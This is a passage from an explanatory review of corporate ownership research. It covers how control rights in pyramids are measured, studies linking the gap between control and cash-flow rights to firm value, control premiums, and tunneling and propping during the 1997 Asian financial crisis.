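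With the direct stake, the family counts as controlling both A and B at a threshold of 30 percent but neither at anything higher, so 30 percent is the critical threshold for each. In a simple pyramid, the critical threshold always equals the weakest link. The two can differ when an owner has several routes to a company. If A held 40 percent of B instead of 25, the weakest-link rule would give the family 35 percent of the control of B, which is its own 5 percent plus the 30 percent from the smaller link in the chain through A. The critical threshold would still be 30 percent, because above that the family loses A and has only its own 5 percent of B.

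A third method adds up all the votes that the family casts once it has passed some lower threshold, such as 20 percent. In the same case, the total is 45 percent. The Korean regulator measures control this way. Almeida and colleagues argue that the survey of 27 economies by La Porta and colleagues used something close to this method, although other researchers often say it used the weakest-link rule.

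The two methods produce very different wedges for the same companies. In chaebol companies, the family's median share of cash-flow rights is 13 percent. Its median share of control is 68 percent if researchers add up its votes, but 30 percent if they use the critical threshold. The gap between the medians is 55 percentage points by the first method and 17 by the second.

Loops also create a problem that the critical threshold does not solve. Claessens and colleagues describe a shareholder who owns 25 percent of company A, which owns all of company B, which owns 50 percent of A. They put the shareholder's control of A at 50 percent, 25 directly and 25 through the loop. Elimination gives 75 percent, because A and B each stay on the list as long as the other does. A procedure that started with the shareholder's own votes, and added companies only after the shareholder had won control of them,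 would give 25 percent. For thresholds between 25 and 75 percent, the condition for the controlled set has two solutions, one with both companies in it and one with neither.

Ownership of real companies can be just as circular. In the early 1990s, the German insurer Allianz seemed to control itself, because it held the largest block of votes in its own largest shareholder, another insurer.

### Who holds the other votes

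Thresholds also matter in law, because controlling shareholders owe other investors duties that ordinary shareholders do not. In a case over Elon Musk's pay, a court in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, treated him as Tesla's controlling shareholder although he held only 22 percent of the voting stock. In 2025 the state's legislature passed a law under which nobody with less than one third of the votes can count as controlling through stock ownership alone. The law also counts shareholders as controlling if they have a contractual right to appoint most of the board, according to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

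A one-third threshold is a poor guide to which shareholders can win a vote. In *Shareholder Voting Power* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, April 2026), the law professor Jonathon Zytnick reports how often the largest shareholder's votes would decide the outcome in American public companies, across the possible coalitions of other shareholders. Of the largest shareholders who held 25 to 30 percent, about two thirds were decisive in over 80 percent of coalitions, and nearly a third were decisive in over 99 percent. Some who held only about 20 percent were also decisive in over 99 percent of coalitions.

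The reason is that the other shares are usually split into small holdings. In the 25 to 30 percent group, the typical largest shareholder held more stock than the next four combined. Individual investors also vote less often than institutions, which gives a large block a greater share of the votes cast.

The size of the largest stake explained only about half of the variation in voting power. Adding the concentration of the other large holdings raised this to 84 percent. A shareholder with 22 percent and many small opponents may therefore have more power than one with 35 percent and several large opponents. The family's control of B depends heavily on who owns the other 70 percent, which neither the weakest-link rule nor the critical threshold reflects.

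Zytnick measured only the power to win votes, so his figures would not capture a founder's influence over managers. Still, a study with a one-third threshold would probably classify many dominated American companies as widely held.

### Objections to the weakest-link rule

In *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration*, Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009) give the most detailed criticism of the weakest-link rule. They argue that it has no theory behind it and sometimes gives answers that nobody would accept.

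Suppose one owner has 26 percent of an intermediate company, another owner has 90 percent of a different one, and each intermediate company holds 25 percent of a company below it. The rule gives both owners 25 percent of the control at the bottom, although only the first could lose a vote at the intermediate company.

Long ownership chains may also make the wedge look larger than it is. An owner who holds 25 percent of a company directly gets the same control score, 25 percent, as an owner who reaches the company through four links of 25 percent each. The second owner has only 0.4 percent of the cash flow, so a researcher would record a wedge of 24.6 points, or a ratio of 64. But that owner can lose control at any of the four links, so part of the recorded wedge may be control the owner does not really have.

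The rule also does not handle several large owners well. Suppose two companies each own half of a third. Two people own 25 and 75 percent of the first company, and two others own 60 and 40 percent of the second. Applying the rule to all four gives them 25, 50, 50 and 40 percent of the control of the third company, for a total of 165 percent.

Studies differ in how they assign control when a firm has more than one large owner. La Porta and colleagues assigned it to the largest owner. Claessens and colleagues, in their survey of East Asia, divided it equally among the owners who met the threshold. Under this method, if a family has 30 percent of the votes and a widely held corporation has 10 percent, each gets half the control at a 10 percent threshold, and the family gets all of it at a 20 percent threshold.

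Second large owners are common. Edwards and Weichenrieder cite a study in which 45 percent of the European companies with a controlling owner, and 32 percent of the Asian ones, had a second owner with at least 10 percent of the votes. This second owner might restrain the controlling owner or join in taking value from the other shareholders, and we can't tell which from the register alone.

Who appears to control a company can depend on which ownership chain a researcher follows. In 1991, Siemens held a third of the votes in Linotype-Hell, a printing-equipment company, and a firm called Frega held a sixth. The Siemens family had 10 percent of Siemens, and Commerzbank had 40 percent of Frega. Following the largest block leads to the Siemens family, with 10 percent of the control under the weakest-link rule, which counts the smallest stake in the chain. But *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*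 (Edwards and Weichenrieder, 2004) points out that the same rule gives Commerzbank 16.7 percent through the smaller block.

### When the chain ends at an unlisted company

Many ownership chains lead to a private company that does not publish its shareholders. If A were such a company, a researcher would know that it held 25 percent of B but not who owned A. Faccio and Lang treated unlisted companies without ownership data as families. In the example (without the direct stake), the supposed family would then hold 25 percent of both the votes and the cash-flow rights in B, and the measured wedge would fall from 17.5 points to zero.

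This assumption affected 265 of the 704 German companies in their sample. It may be reasonable for many of them, since a private company often belongs to one family. Edwards and Weichenrieder instead dropped companies whose chains ended this way, which gave them more reliable data but left them with too few pyramids.

For 163 companies in both samples, average control rights were almost the same in Edwards and Weichenrieder's data and Faccio and Lang's, at about 49 and 50 percent respectively. Average cash-flow rights were 40 and 44 percent, and the average wedge was 8.9 and 5.3 points. Treating private companies as families would produce a difference in this direction, but the data are also from different years, 1993 and 1996.

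Korea largely avoids the problem because its regulator also requires reports on unlisted companies, which make up 74 percent of the yearly records that Almeida and colleagues used.

### Testing the measures on German companies

Edwards and Weichenrieder tested whether the choice of measure changes the results, using 207 listed German companies from 1991 to 1993. As an alternative to counting votes, they used a voting power index, which measures how often an owner's votes turn a losing side into a winning one. Under simple majority rule, an owner with 60 percent of the votes has 100 percent of the control on this index. If that owner also has 60 percent of the cash-flow rights, the wedge is 40 points, even without a pyramid or special class of shares.

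| How they measured the largest owner's control | What can create a gap | Average gap with cash-flow rights | Records with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes held directly | Unequal voting rights | 2.1 points | 88% |
| Weakest link | Unequal voting rights and pyramids | 8.4 points | 49% |
| Index, direct stakes only | Unequal voting rights and large blocks | 22.8 points | 5% |
| Index, traced through chains | All of these | 26.0 points | 5% |

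Most of the gap on the index comes from plain control blocks, and tracing the chains adds only about 3 points. But the split depends on what counts as full control. Some decisions at German companies, such as mergers, usually need 75 percent of the votes. If full control requires 75 percent, the average gap on the index falls to 7.0 points for direct stakes and 8.7 points for traced ones.

The theory applies to a plain block of shares as well as to a pyramid, because the controller's incentives depend on their stake and not on the device used to keep control. But anyone studying the effect of pyramids or dual-class shares, perhaps for a government considering a ban, needs to separate the gap these devices create from the gap any majority owner has.

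Edwards and Weichenrieder then tested whether changes in the largest owner's rights within each company over the three years were associated with changes in its market-to-book ratio. When they measured control by directly held votes, the ratio was lower when the owner had more control and higher when the owner had more cash-flow rights, as theory predicts if private benefits dominate. The index gave similar results in most versions. Under the weakest-link rule, neither control rights nor cash-flow rights had a visible effect.

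The weakest-link measure gave the expected results for companies without a pyramid, but no clear result for companies with one, which are the cases the rule is meant to handle. Overall, measures that traced ownership chains did no better than measures that ignored them.

Five of their six measures gave results consistent with firm value depending on the difference between the two rights, though two of these did so only for companies outside pyramids. Using these five, they estimated that removing the average gap would raise the market-to-book ratio by 4.9 to 7.6 percent. The sixth, a version of the index that traced chains and required 75 percent of the votes, gave results they could not easily interpret. They did not run a similar test for the ratio of control to cash-flow rights, so their results do not show that the difference is the better measure.

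This is decent evidence against relying on the weakest link alone, but weaker evidence that pyramids do not matter. Each company's ownership changed little over three years, so the estimates depend on a few changes. The sample also had too few pyramids, and families may build pyramids for other reasons, such as financing new companies. Other studies that used the weakest-link rule, in East Asia and continental Europe, did find that firms with a larger wedge had lower value.

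Ignoring ownership chains would also be a much bigger mistake in Korea than in Germany. If one chaebol company holds 40 percent of another, a measure that stops at the first shareholder would record an owner with 40 percent of both the votes and the cash flow. It would show no wedge and omit the controlling family.

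## Comparing the value of firms with and without a wedge

In a company with one vote per share, a family that doubles its stake from 20 to 40 percent bears more of any loss and also becomes harder to remove. If companies with larger family stakes are worth more or less than others, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from better incentives and how much from entrenchment. Studies of American companies long had this problem, because large American shareholders usually have about as many votes as equity. Researchers can avoid it by including companies with a wedge. If two families each have 30 percent of the votes, but one has 30 percent of the equity and the other has 10, they have the same power but different incentives.

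In practice, researchers put cash-flow rights and the wedge into one regression:

market-to-book ratio = constant + *b* × cash-flow rights + *d* × (control rights − cash-flow rights) + other factors.

A family that buys ordinary voting shares gains equity and votes together, so its wedge stays the same and *b* measures the combined effect. The other coefficient, *d*, measures the effect of extra votes without equity. Subtracting *d* from *b* isolates the incentive effect, which is the effect of extra equity without votes. If private benefits dominate, *d* should be negative and *b* − *d* positive.

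### East Asia in 1996

Claessens and colleagues ran this regression on 1,301 companies in eight economies, using ownership and share prices from the end of 1996. They started with the companies in their earlier survey and dropped the 1,240 Japanese ones, partly because Japanese banks and their affiliates often act together in ways that ownership records do not show. They also dropped financial firms and regulated utilities, whose market-to-book ratios are hard to compare with those of other companies. With a control threshold of 10 percent, only 4 percent of the remaining companies had no controlling owner. The regression also accounted for each company's industry, age, size, recent sales growth and capital spending.

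The market-to-book ratio was 0.0073 higher for each extra percentage point of cash-flow rights and 0.0103 lower for each extra point of wedge. Both estimates were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates so far from zero. To compare the importance of cash-flow rights and the wedge, Claessens and colleagues used the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies between companies. The ratio was 0.091 higher, or 6.4 percent of the average, for one standard deviation more of cash-flow rights (about 12 points). It was 0.076 lower, or 5.3 percent of the average, for one standard deviation more of wedge (about 7 points).

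In the earlier example, a family holds 7.5 percent of company B's equity and 25 percent of its votes. On these estimates, a company whose family held 5 percentage points more of both would have a ratio about 0.04 higher than company B's. If the family held 5 points more of the votes alone, the ratio would be 0.05 lower, and if it held 5 points more of the equity alone, the ratio would be 0.09 higher. The estimates come from comparing different companies, so a single company's ratio might not change by these amounts if its ownership changed.

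Small wedges did not seem to reduce firm value. Companies with a wedge of 11 to 15 points had a higher average value than those with 1 to 10 points, and value fell steadily only beyond 15. Claessens and colleagues therefore ran another regression that split companies with a wedge into two groups at the median wedge of 15.1 points. Those below the median were worth about the same as companies with no wedge. Those above it had a ratio 0.126 lower than those below, a difference of about 9 percent of the average. The article reports this result as significant at the 1 percent level, but its printed standard error of 0.055 implies a level closer to 2 percent.

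Companies in the same business group may support one another or take resources from one another, so treating them as separate observations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Claessens and colleagues merged each group into a single observation, which left 872 observations, and the results barely changed.

Claessens and colleagues then looked at owners by type. Families were the largest shareholders in 908 companies, states in 111, and widely held corporations or financial institutions in 282. A larger equity stake went with higher value for all three. A wider wedge went with clearly lower value in family companies and somewhat lower value in state companies, though the result for state companies was significant only at the 10 percent level. The wedge had no significant effect when the owner was a widely held corporation or financial institution. They suggest that managers at these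 institutions have fewer ways to divert money to themselves. This fits the theory, since a bank manager who takes money out of a subsidiary mostly enriches the bank's shareholders. But the differences between owner types are not very robust. When the regressions used the two wedge categories instead of the exact wedge, the discount for family companies was no longer significant.

Pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares were each associated with lower firm value, but none of the three results was statistically significant on its own. The lack of significance is unsurprising for dual-class shares, because only 43 companies had them and 37 of those were Korean. Among family companies alone, pyramids had a negative effect that was significant at the 10 percent level.

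The results also varied by economy:

| Economy | Companies | More cash-flow rights | Wider wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 225 | Higher value | Lower value |
| Indonesia | 132 | Higher value | Lower value |
| Malaysia | 171 | Higher value | Lower value |
| Thailand | 110 | Higher value | Lower value |
| Korea | 281 | Higher value | Lower, not significant |
| Philippines | 77 | Higher, not significant | Lower, not significant |
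| Taiwan | 129 | Lower, not significant | Lower, not significant |
| Singapore | 176 | Lower value | Lower, not significant |

Singapore's odd result comes from its many state-controlled companies. Without them, more equity goes with slightly higher value there too. Korea's result is more puzzling, because Korea has the largest sample and is known for family groups with wide wedges. The missing data on unlisted companies may be part of the reason, because they make the Korean wedges inaccurate, and random errors in a measure usually push its estimated effect toward zero.

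The whole regression explains only about 7 percent of the variation in market-to-book ratios. The average discount can still be real, but an investor could learn very little about a company's value from its wedge.

### The largest companies in 27 countries

La Porta and colleagues tested their model on 539 large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Each company had a shareholder who controlled more than 10 percent of the votes. They measured value with Tobin's q, which they calculated in nearly the same way as the market-to-book ratio. Tobin's q was about 0.28 higher in countries whose company law comes from English common law, which generally gives shareholders more protection, than in civil-law countries.

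More equity in the controller's hands went with higher value here too, but the effect was small. In civil-law countries, a company whose controller had 30 percent of the cash-flow rights had a q only 0.026 higher than one whose controller had 20 percent. The estimates from East Asia imply a difference of 0.073. When La Porta and colleagues added the wedge to the regression, it had no significant effect. (Later articles sometimes cite the study as evidence that a wedge lowers value, which overstates what it found.)

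One reason may be that the wedges were small. On average, controllers in the sample had 39 percent of the votes and 29 percent of the cash-flow rights, and this 10-point gap is smaller than those at which the East Asian discount appears. When votes and equity are so close, a regression can't easily separate their effects. La Porta and colleagues think this also weakened their estimate of the incentive effect, because the owners with more equity also had more power. Their choice of each country's largest companies probably matters too, because these companies get more public scrutiny and often list their shares abroad, which gives their controllers less freedom to take money.

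### Western Europe and the choice of device

The largest of these studies, *Incentive and Entrenchment Effects in European Ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2009), covers 4,096 companies in 14 Western European countries. Bennedsen and Nielsen added Danish and Swedish companies to Faccio and Lang's ownership data. They compared each company with others in the same country and industry, using average values for 1996 to 1998.

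Companies with dual-class shares, a pyramid or a similar device had an average market-to-book ratio of 1.17, compared with 1.36 for other companies. The gap was almost the same after controlling for size, debt, growth and other differences, and came to about 14 percent of the average company's value.

In Europe, the size of the wedge mattered less than its presence. A wedge ten points larger was associated with a value about 3 percent lower, and this estimate just missed significance at the 5 percent level. In East Asia, the same increase was associated with a value about 7 percent lower, while the presence of a wedge made no visible difference. Bennedsen and Nielsen suggest that investors can easily see that a company has two classes of shares or belongs to a pyramid, but need much more information to work out the exact wedge. That seems plausible for Europe, but it doesn't explain why East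 Asian investors, who had even less information, would respond to the size. Companies with two share classes or pyramids may also differ from other companies in ways unrelated to the wedge.

Other parts of the European results fit the theory better. The discount was 23 percent in family companies, and it was also larger than average where the controller had little equity. It seemed to be larger still in media, sport, entertainment and advertising, where owning a company may be a pleasure in itself, but there were too few companies to be sure.

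Dual-class companies were worth about 19 percent less than companies without any device for separating votes from equity, and companies in pyramids about 8 percent less. The difference between the two discounts was clearly statistically significant. The theory doesn't easily explain this difference, because it holds that only the controller's votes and equity matter, not the device that separates them. Bennedsen and Nielsen link the larger discount on dual-class companies to fewer takeovers, weaker operating performance, lower payouts to shareholders and slower asset growth.

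Part of the dual-class discount could come from how Bennedsen and Nielsen measured value. The shares with extra votes often have no market price, because the founder never lists them, so they valued these shares at the price of the listed ones. If unlisted shares made up a fifth of a company's equity and were worth 30 percent more than the listed shares, this method would leave out about 6 percent of the equity's value.

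Devices differ even more in the United States, and a company can use several at once, so Villalonga and Amit split the wedge into the part due to each device. In their example, a family owns 80 percent of company A, which has 40 percent of the shares and 60 percent of the votes in company B. The family owns 32 percent of B's equity (80 percent of 40 percent), and multiplying the votes down the chain in the same way gives it 48 percent of the votes. Under the weakest-link rule, it controls 60 percent of the votes. Dual-class shares therefore account for 16 points of the 28-point wedge (48 minus 32), and the pyramid accounts for the other 12 (60 minus 48).

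Villalonga and Amit found that, among large American companies, dual-class shares were associated with lower value, as was a family holding more board seats than its votes would justify. Pyramids and voting agreements were associated with higher value. They had expected this difference because dual-class shares and extra board seats only add control, while pyramids and voting agreements can have other uses. Under a voting agreement, large shareholders may restrain one another because they have to agree before acting. An American pyramid may be left over from a joint venture or a partial spin-off, and the company in the middle may be partly owned by a private equity or pension fund that monitors the family closely.

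That explanation could also account for the smaller discount on European pyramids, if some of them began as ordinary acquisitions. It probably doesn't apply to a family group in Indonesia or Thailand, where the same few relatives may run several of the group's companies.

### Does investor protection explain the differences?

If a controller's small stake leads to more diversion, and good law limits diversion, the wedge should cost outside investors most where the law is weak. Some evidence supports this. Lins (2003) studied more than 1,000 companies in 18 emerging markets and found lower value in firms whose managers had more votes than equity. According to *The Principle of Proportional Ownership, Investor Protection and Firm Value* (2006), an earlier version of Bennedsen and Nielsen's study, Lins also found that managerial control and large outside shareholders made more difference in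 countries with weak investor protection. In East Asia, the benefit of a larger equity stake was greatest in economies with weaker governance, such as Indonesia and Korea.

Bennedsen and Nielsen found the opposite in Europe, where the discount on companies with a wedge was larger in countries that protect shareholders better. They measured protection with an index that counts six legal rights of shareholders, such as voting by mail. The discount was not significant in countries that scored 3 or less, and became significant at a score of 3.5. It was around 20 percent in Britain, Ireland and Scandinavia, which protect shareholders best. A second index, based on lawyers' answers about protection against self-dealing, gave the same pattern. Bennedsen and Nielsen kept the finding in their published article, *Incentive and entrenchment effects in European ownership* (2010).

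In their explanation, a controller with extra votes can supervise managers more easily. Where the law is weak, this supervision may benefit other shareholders enough to make up for what the controller takes. Where the law already restrains managers, other shareholders gain little from the supervision and still suffer the diversion. The explanation requires that better law restrain managers more than it restrains controllers. If better law mainly restrains controllers, the model predicts a smaller discount in countries with good law, and Bennedsen and Nielsen acknowledge that the model gives no clear prediction either way. Their second index makes the explanation harder to accept because it covers self-dealing by controllers as well as by managers.

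There may be a simpler explanation, because each company is compared with others in its own country. If investors in a country with weak laws expect every controlling owner to take money, they will pay little for all controlled companies, and those with a wedge will not look especially cheap. Dual-class shares, which had the larger discount, were also common in Scandinavia and absent in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. With only 14 countries, a few unusual ones can shape the result.

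Investor protection does not explain the East Asian results either. On the version of the six-right index that La Porta and colleagues used, Hong Kong scored 5 and Korea 2, but the discount for a wide wedge was significant in Hong Kong and not in Korea. Differences in law clearly affect how much investors pay for shares in general, but the evidence that they determine how much a wedge lowers a firm's value is much weaker and partly contradictory.

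### What buyers pay for votes and control

Some economists have tried to measure private benefits more directly, by looking at what people pay for control. If a voting share costs $13 and a non-voting share in the same company with the same dividends costs $10, the voting premium is 30 percent. A small investor has no use for the vote but will pay for it because a bidder might need it one day. If there is a one in ten chance of a takeover contest in which voting shares sell for $30 more than non-voting ones, the vote is worth about $3 today.

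Nenova (2003) found that the price premium for shares with more voting rights varied widely across Western Europe, from about 30 percent in Italy to zero in Denmark, and was generally lower in countries with better investor protection. Because both share classes belong to the same company, differences in industry or management cannot explain the gap in their prices.

The voting premium depends on both the chance of a control contest and the size of the private benefits. When a founder has 60 percent of the votes and will never sell, no bidder needs anyone else's votes, so the premium can be close to zero even if the founder takes large private benefits. Measuring the premium also requires two listed classes of shares, which many companies with a wedge lack. Shares with extra votes often trade less, and investors may pay less for shares that are hard to sell.

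A second method uses sales of controlling blocks. Suppose a buyer pays the controller $15 a share for 30 percent of a company, and the shares trade at $10 just after the sale is announced. The buyer has paid a premium of $5 a share, which totals 15 percent of the company's market value. Researchers use the price after the announcement because it reflects how investors expect the company to do under its new owner. The premium should therefore represent benefits that the buyer does not expect to share with other shareholders.

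*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) uses block sales to compare countries and finds an average premium of 20 percent in Portugal. Bennedsen and Nielsen report average premiums in Northern Europe of about 1 percent for blocks and 2 percent for votes.

The premium paid in a block sale reflects the value of control that no small investor could buy on the stock exchange, but it too is an incomplete measure. Controllers who value control most may never sell. A seller who bargains badly gets only part of what control is worth to the buyer, and a law that entitles all shareholders to the same price can eliminate the premium without removing the private benefits. The premium also leaves out whatever the controller wastes in getting money out of the company, so it can understate what outside investors lose. It can overstate their loss when a buyer pays extra for the prestige of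 owning, say, a newspaper, which costs the other shareholders nothing.

Both kinds of premium tend to be highest where the law is weak, but the European discount on companies with a wedge is highest where the law is strong. Bennedsen and Nielsen use this contrast to defend their results. If the discount came from leaving control premiums out of the value of the company, it should be largest in countries with large premiums, but it is smaller there.

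The two findings can both be true because the premium and the discount measure different things. A premium reflects the value of control in any company, including one whose family owns 60 percent of both the votes and the equity. The discount reflects how companies with a wedge are valued relative to other companies in the same country. High premiums in Italy therefore suggest that Italian controllers enjoy large private benefits, but they don't suggest that a wedge increases those benefits.

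### Who bears the cost of a lower price

A low share price doesn't mean that minority shareholders have lost money, because the price they paid may already have allowed for the controller's diversion. Suppose a company could pay a dividend of $10 a share every year, and investors want a return of 10 percent. With an honest controller, they would pay $100 a share. If they expect the controller to divert $2 a share each year, they will pay only $80, and the remaining $8 dividend gives them the 10 percent they wanted.

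The loss falls on whoever owned the shares when investors first learned of or expected the diversion. If that was before the company went public, the founder bore the loss, as in Jensen and Meckling's model. If the controller later starts taking $3 a share, the dividend falls to $7 and the price to $70, and the people who paid $80 lose $10 a share. Minority shareholders are therefore most at risk when a controller widens the wedge after they buy, or when diversion turns out to be worse than they expected. Comparing values across companies can't distinguish shareholders who were surprised by diversion from those who bought at a discount that allowed for it.

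Comparing firm values also can't show how much of the missing value was destroyed rather than taken by controllers. Across all the European companies with a wedge, Bennedsen and Nielsen found no clear difference in operating performance, bankruptcy risk, dividends or growth, although dual-class companies had weaker results. They suggest that controllers may take their share after the business has earned its money, which leaves less for outsiders without hurting the company's performance. But high salaries and sales at low prices to a controller's other firms would normally reduce reported profits, so if these were common, some sign of them should have appeared. However, the regressions explained only about 4 percent of the variation in return on assets, so a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

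Even if buyers pay a fair price, the discount can do harm by making it more expensive to raise money. A founder who needs $8 million has to sell 100,000 shares at $80 but only 80,000 at $100. Some founders will decide that selling shares isn't worth it and leave a good project unbuilt. A comparison of listed companies will not include the companies that never went public.

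## The 1997 Asian financial crisis as a test

Companies with a wedge differ from others in many ways, so comparing their values at one date can't show that the wedge caused any difference in value. The Asian financial crisis let economists compare changes in value instead. It began in July 1997, and over the following year share prices and currencies fell steeply across much of East Asia. Owners had acquired their stakes before the crisis, and few had time to change them. If a wedge tempts controllers to take more from the company when business turns bad, companies with a wedge should have lost more of their value than others in the same country and industry.

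### Why bad times should increase diversion

Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, use a formula that links diversion to the return on investment. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of a company decides how much of its retained earnings to take, and the company invests the rest. Each invested dollar brings in *R* dollars, of which the controller's share is *aR*. The cost of taking money rises as in La Porta and colleagues' model, so the controller stops when another dollar, minus that cost, is worth no more than *aR*. The amount taken is then

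*S* = *m*(1 − *aR*),

where *m* is what the controller would take with no stake in the results. It is higher where the law is weaker.

When *R* falls, every controller takes more, because money left in the company earns less. The table applies the formula to a company with $100 million of retained earnings and an *m* of $40 million.

| Controller's equity | Taken when a dollar returns $1.25 | Taken when a dollar returns $0.75 | Fall in what the investment brings in |
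|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $30 million | $34 million | 43% |
| 50% | $15 million | $25 million | 47% |

The controller with less equity diverts more in both periods, but diversion increases more in the crisis for the controller with more equity. This is because the controller with less equity was already taking most of what the law allowed. The formula on its own therefore predicts that a company with a wedge is always worth less than one without, but loses a slightly smaller share of its value in a crisis.

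The prediction that researchers tested follows only if something else restrained controllers in good times, possibly the hope of selling more shares later. Suppose both controllers took nothing before the crisis, to protect their reputations, and the crisis ended any chance of raising money. What the investment brings in would then fall by 60 percent under the controller with a fifth of the equity and by 55 percent under the one with half. The test therefore depends on whether controllers had been holding back before the crisis, which share prices alone can't establish.

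### Share prices during the crisis

Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied 800 companies in eight East Asian economies. During the crisis, companies whose managers had a high level of control rights but had separated those rights from their cash-flow rights had stock returns 10 to 20 percentage points lower than other companies.

A gap of that size matters a great deal when all prices are falling. If shares in the other companies lost 60 percent, a $100 investment in them would have shrunk to $40, and the same investment in a company with powerful managers and a wedge would have shrunk to between $20 and $30. In an earlier version of the article, Lemmon and Lins (2001) found evidence of the same effect in Tobin's q.

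Claessens and colleagues found that East Asian companies with a wide wedge already traded at a discount at the end of 1996, and the extra fall in the crisis added to it. This fall doesn't show that investors were naive, because if they had allowed for a small chance of a crisis, prices would still have dropped when one came.

Mitton had earlier examined 398 companies in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, looking at features that might make diversion harder rather than at the wedge itself. Share prices held up better at companies that had American depositary receipts (certificates that let Americans trade foreign shares), an auditor from one of the six largest accounting firms, larger outside shareholders, or a single line of business. These results fit the theory, because an outside shareholder or a careful auditor may notice a deal that benefits the controller's relatives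 at the company's expense. But a company that attracts American investors may also have more export income, which gains value when the local currency falls.

Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, made the comparison within Korea, where all companies had the same company law and currency. Returns were lower at companies whose controlling shareholders had more voting rights than cash-flow rights, and at companies that borrowed more from their main banks. Returns were higher at companies with large foreign shareholders who had no ties to the controlling shareholder.

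They also found that chaebol companies with concentrated family ownership lost more value than others. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a family with more equity in a company should have had more reason to look after it. Perhaps families used their healthier companies to rescue weaker ones in the same group.

### Controllers who put money in

Such rescues are called propping, and several became known after the crisis. Lee Kun Hee, head of the family that controlled Samsung, used some of his own wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was nearly bankrupt in the summer of 1999. The controlling shareholders of Charoen Pokphand sold a supermarket chain in Thailand and stakes in a motorcycle maker and a brewery in China, apparently to raise cash for their listed Thai companies.

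The Salim group of Indonesia sold private assets in the Netherlands to support listed businesses in Indonesia and the Philippines. It also moved money from First Pacific, a listed company in Hong Kong, which agreed to pay $650 million for 40 percent of Indofood, a listed company in Indonesia. Some of First Pacific's minority shareholders objected that they were paying for the rescue. The deal propped up Indofood and may have tunneled money out of First Pacific.

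Friedman and colleagues explain propping by adding debt to their model. A company has to make a fixed payment to its lenders each year, and if it can't, it closes. The controller then loses all future dividends and chances to divert money. Controllers may therefore put in their own money to keep the company open, partly so they can keep taking money from it later.

Suppose the company in the earlier example owes its lenders $40 million a year, its controller owns 20 percent, and the company's survival is worth $30 million to the controller. The table follows from the model.

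| Return on each dollar invested | The most the controller can take without a default | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | $68 million | Takes $30 million |
| $0.75 | $47 million | Takes $34 million |
| $0.50 | $20 million | Takes $20 million |
| $0.38 | Nothing, and the company needs $5 million more | Puts in $5 million |
| $0.30 | Nothing, and the company needs $33 million more | Takes $40 million and lets the company fail |

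At a return of 50 cents, the controller wants to take $36 million but takes only $20 million, because taking more would bankrupt the company. At 38 cents, the controller puts private money into the company. Looting it would bring in $40 million but cost $20 million, for a net gain of $20 million. Since survival is worth $30 million, the controller will put in at most about $9 million to avoid a default. If the return falls below about 37 cents, a rescue would cost more than that, so the controller loots the company.

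This gives lenders a reason to lend even where courts can't enforce their claims. In Thailand, for example, a bankruptcy typically took up to ten years, and creditors seem to have recovered very little. In the model, debt protects outside investors because the controller wants to avoid a default, even if nobody can seize the assets. That protection disappears when conditions get bad enough. After Russia devalued its currency in August 1998, most of the banks and companies that collapsed had been looted completely, and their creditors and minority shareholders got nothing.

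The predicted effect of the wedge therefore depends on how hard the crisis hits each company. A controller with a wedge might support a company in moderate trouble, so that its shares fall less than its competitors' shares, and loot one in severe trouble. Friedman and Johnson, in *Propping and Looting when Investor Protection is Weak*, expected returns in countries with weak investor protection to cluster around two values, one for supported companies and one for looted ones. A comparison of average returns, like the one by Lemmon and Lins, combines the two groups and could miss much of what controllers did.

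Propping is hard to observe directly because shareholders don't complain when they receive money. Friedman and colleagues looked for it in share prices. They assumed that a pyramid makes it easier both to tunnel money out of a company and to prop the company up. If so, debt should have done less harm to companies in pyramids than to others during the crisis.

They used stock returns in local currency from July 1997 to August 1998, in the same five countries that Mitton had studied. The period ends before Korea reformed its company boards in 1999, a change that Black, Jang and colleagues (2015) link to reduced tunneling. They excluded financial companies and any company outside a widely used index of emerging-market shares. A debt ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with a return 4.6 points lower among companies outside pyramids, but only 2.4 points lower among companies in pyramids.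 Being in a pyramid was itself associated with a lower return, so pyramid companies with little debt did worse than similar companies outside pyramids.

Both results agree with the model, in which controllers tunnel from some companies and prop up others. But the difference between pyramid and other companies barely reached statistical significance, and support from a controller is only one possible cause. Lenders may have been more patient with a company that had rich affiliates, or the company may have borrowed from a bank in its own group. Most companies in the sample also survived, so the test provides little evidence about looting.

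### Debt, foreign currency and surprise

Studying a crisis avoids one problem with the earlier comparisons, because a company's share price in 1998 can't have caused its ownership structure in 1996. But companies with a wedge may have entered the crisis with other weaknesses.

Debt is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. Across nine Asian economies, Friedman and colleagues found that pyramid companies had debt ratios about two percentage points higher than other companies, after accounting for size, profitability, growth and membership of a family group. Their estimate for companies outside pyramids implies that two extra points of debt would have lowered the return during the crisis by about one percentage point, far too little to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points. The two calculations define the debt ratio slightly differently, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

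Debt could distort other comparisons more. Asian companies listed on a major American exchange had debt ratios about 8 points lower than similar companies, which by the same estimate would have raised their returns by nearly 4 points. In a study that ignored debt, that gain would look like an effect of better disclosure.

The currency of the debt may matter more than the amount. A Thai company that borrowed $10 million when a dollar cost 25 baht owed 250 million baht. If the dollar rose to 40 baht, the company owed 400 million. Before the crisis, its balance sheet looked the same as one with 250 million baht of local loans. If families with pyramids had better access to foreign lenders, their companies' shares would have fallen further even if the families had diverted nothing. Ties to local banks raise a similar problem, because a company whose bank is failing loses its credit whatever its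 owner does.

The test also assumes that the crisis came as a surprise. Friedman and colleagues say it undoubtedly did, but Korea had been in trouble for some time. Joh, in *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System*, disputes the account that when Thailand and Indonesia collapsed, creditors panicked and withdrew their money from sound Korean companies. Korean companies had not been earning high profits, and many failed before the other Asian economies collapsed. The account also requires creditors to have behaved irrationally.

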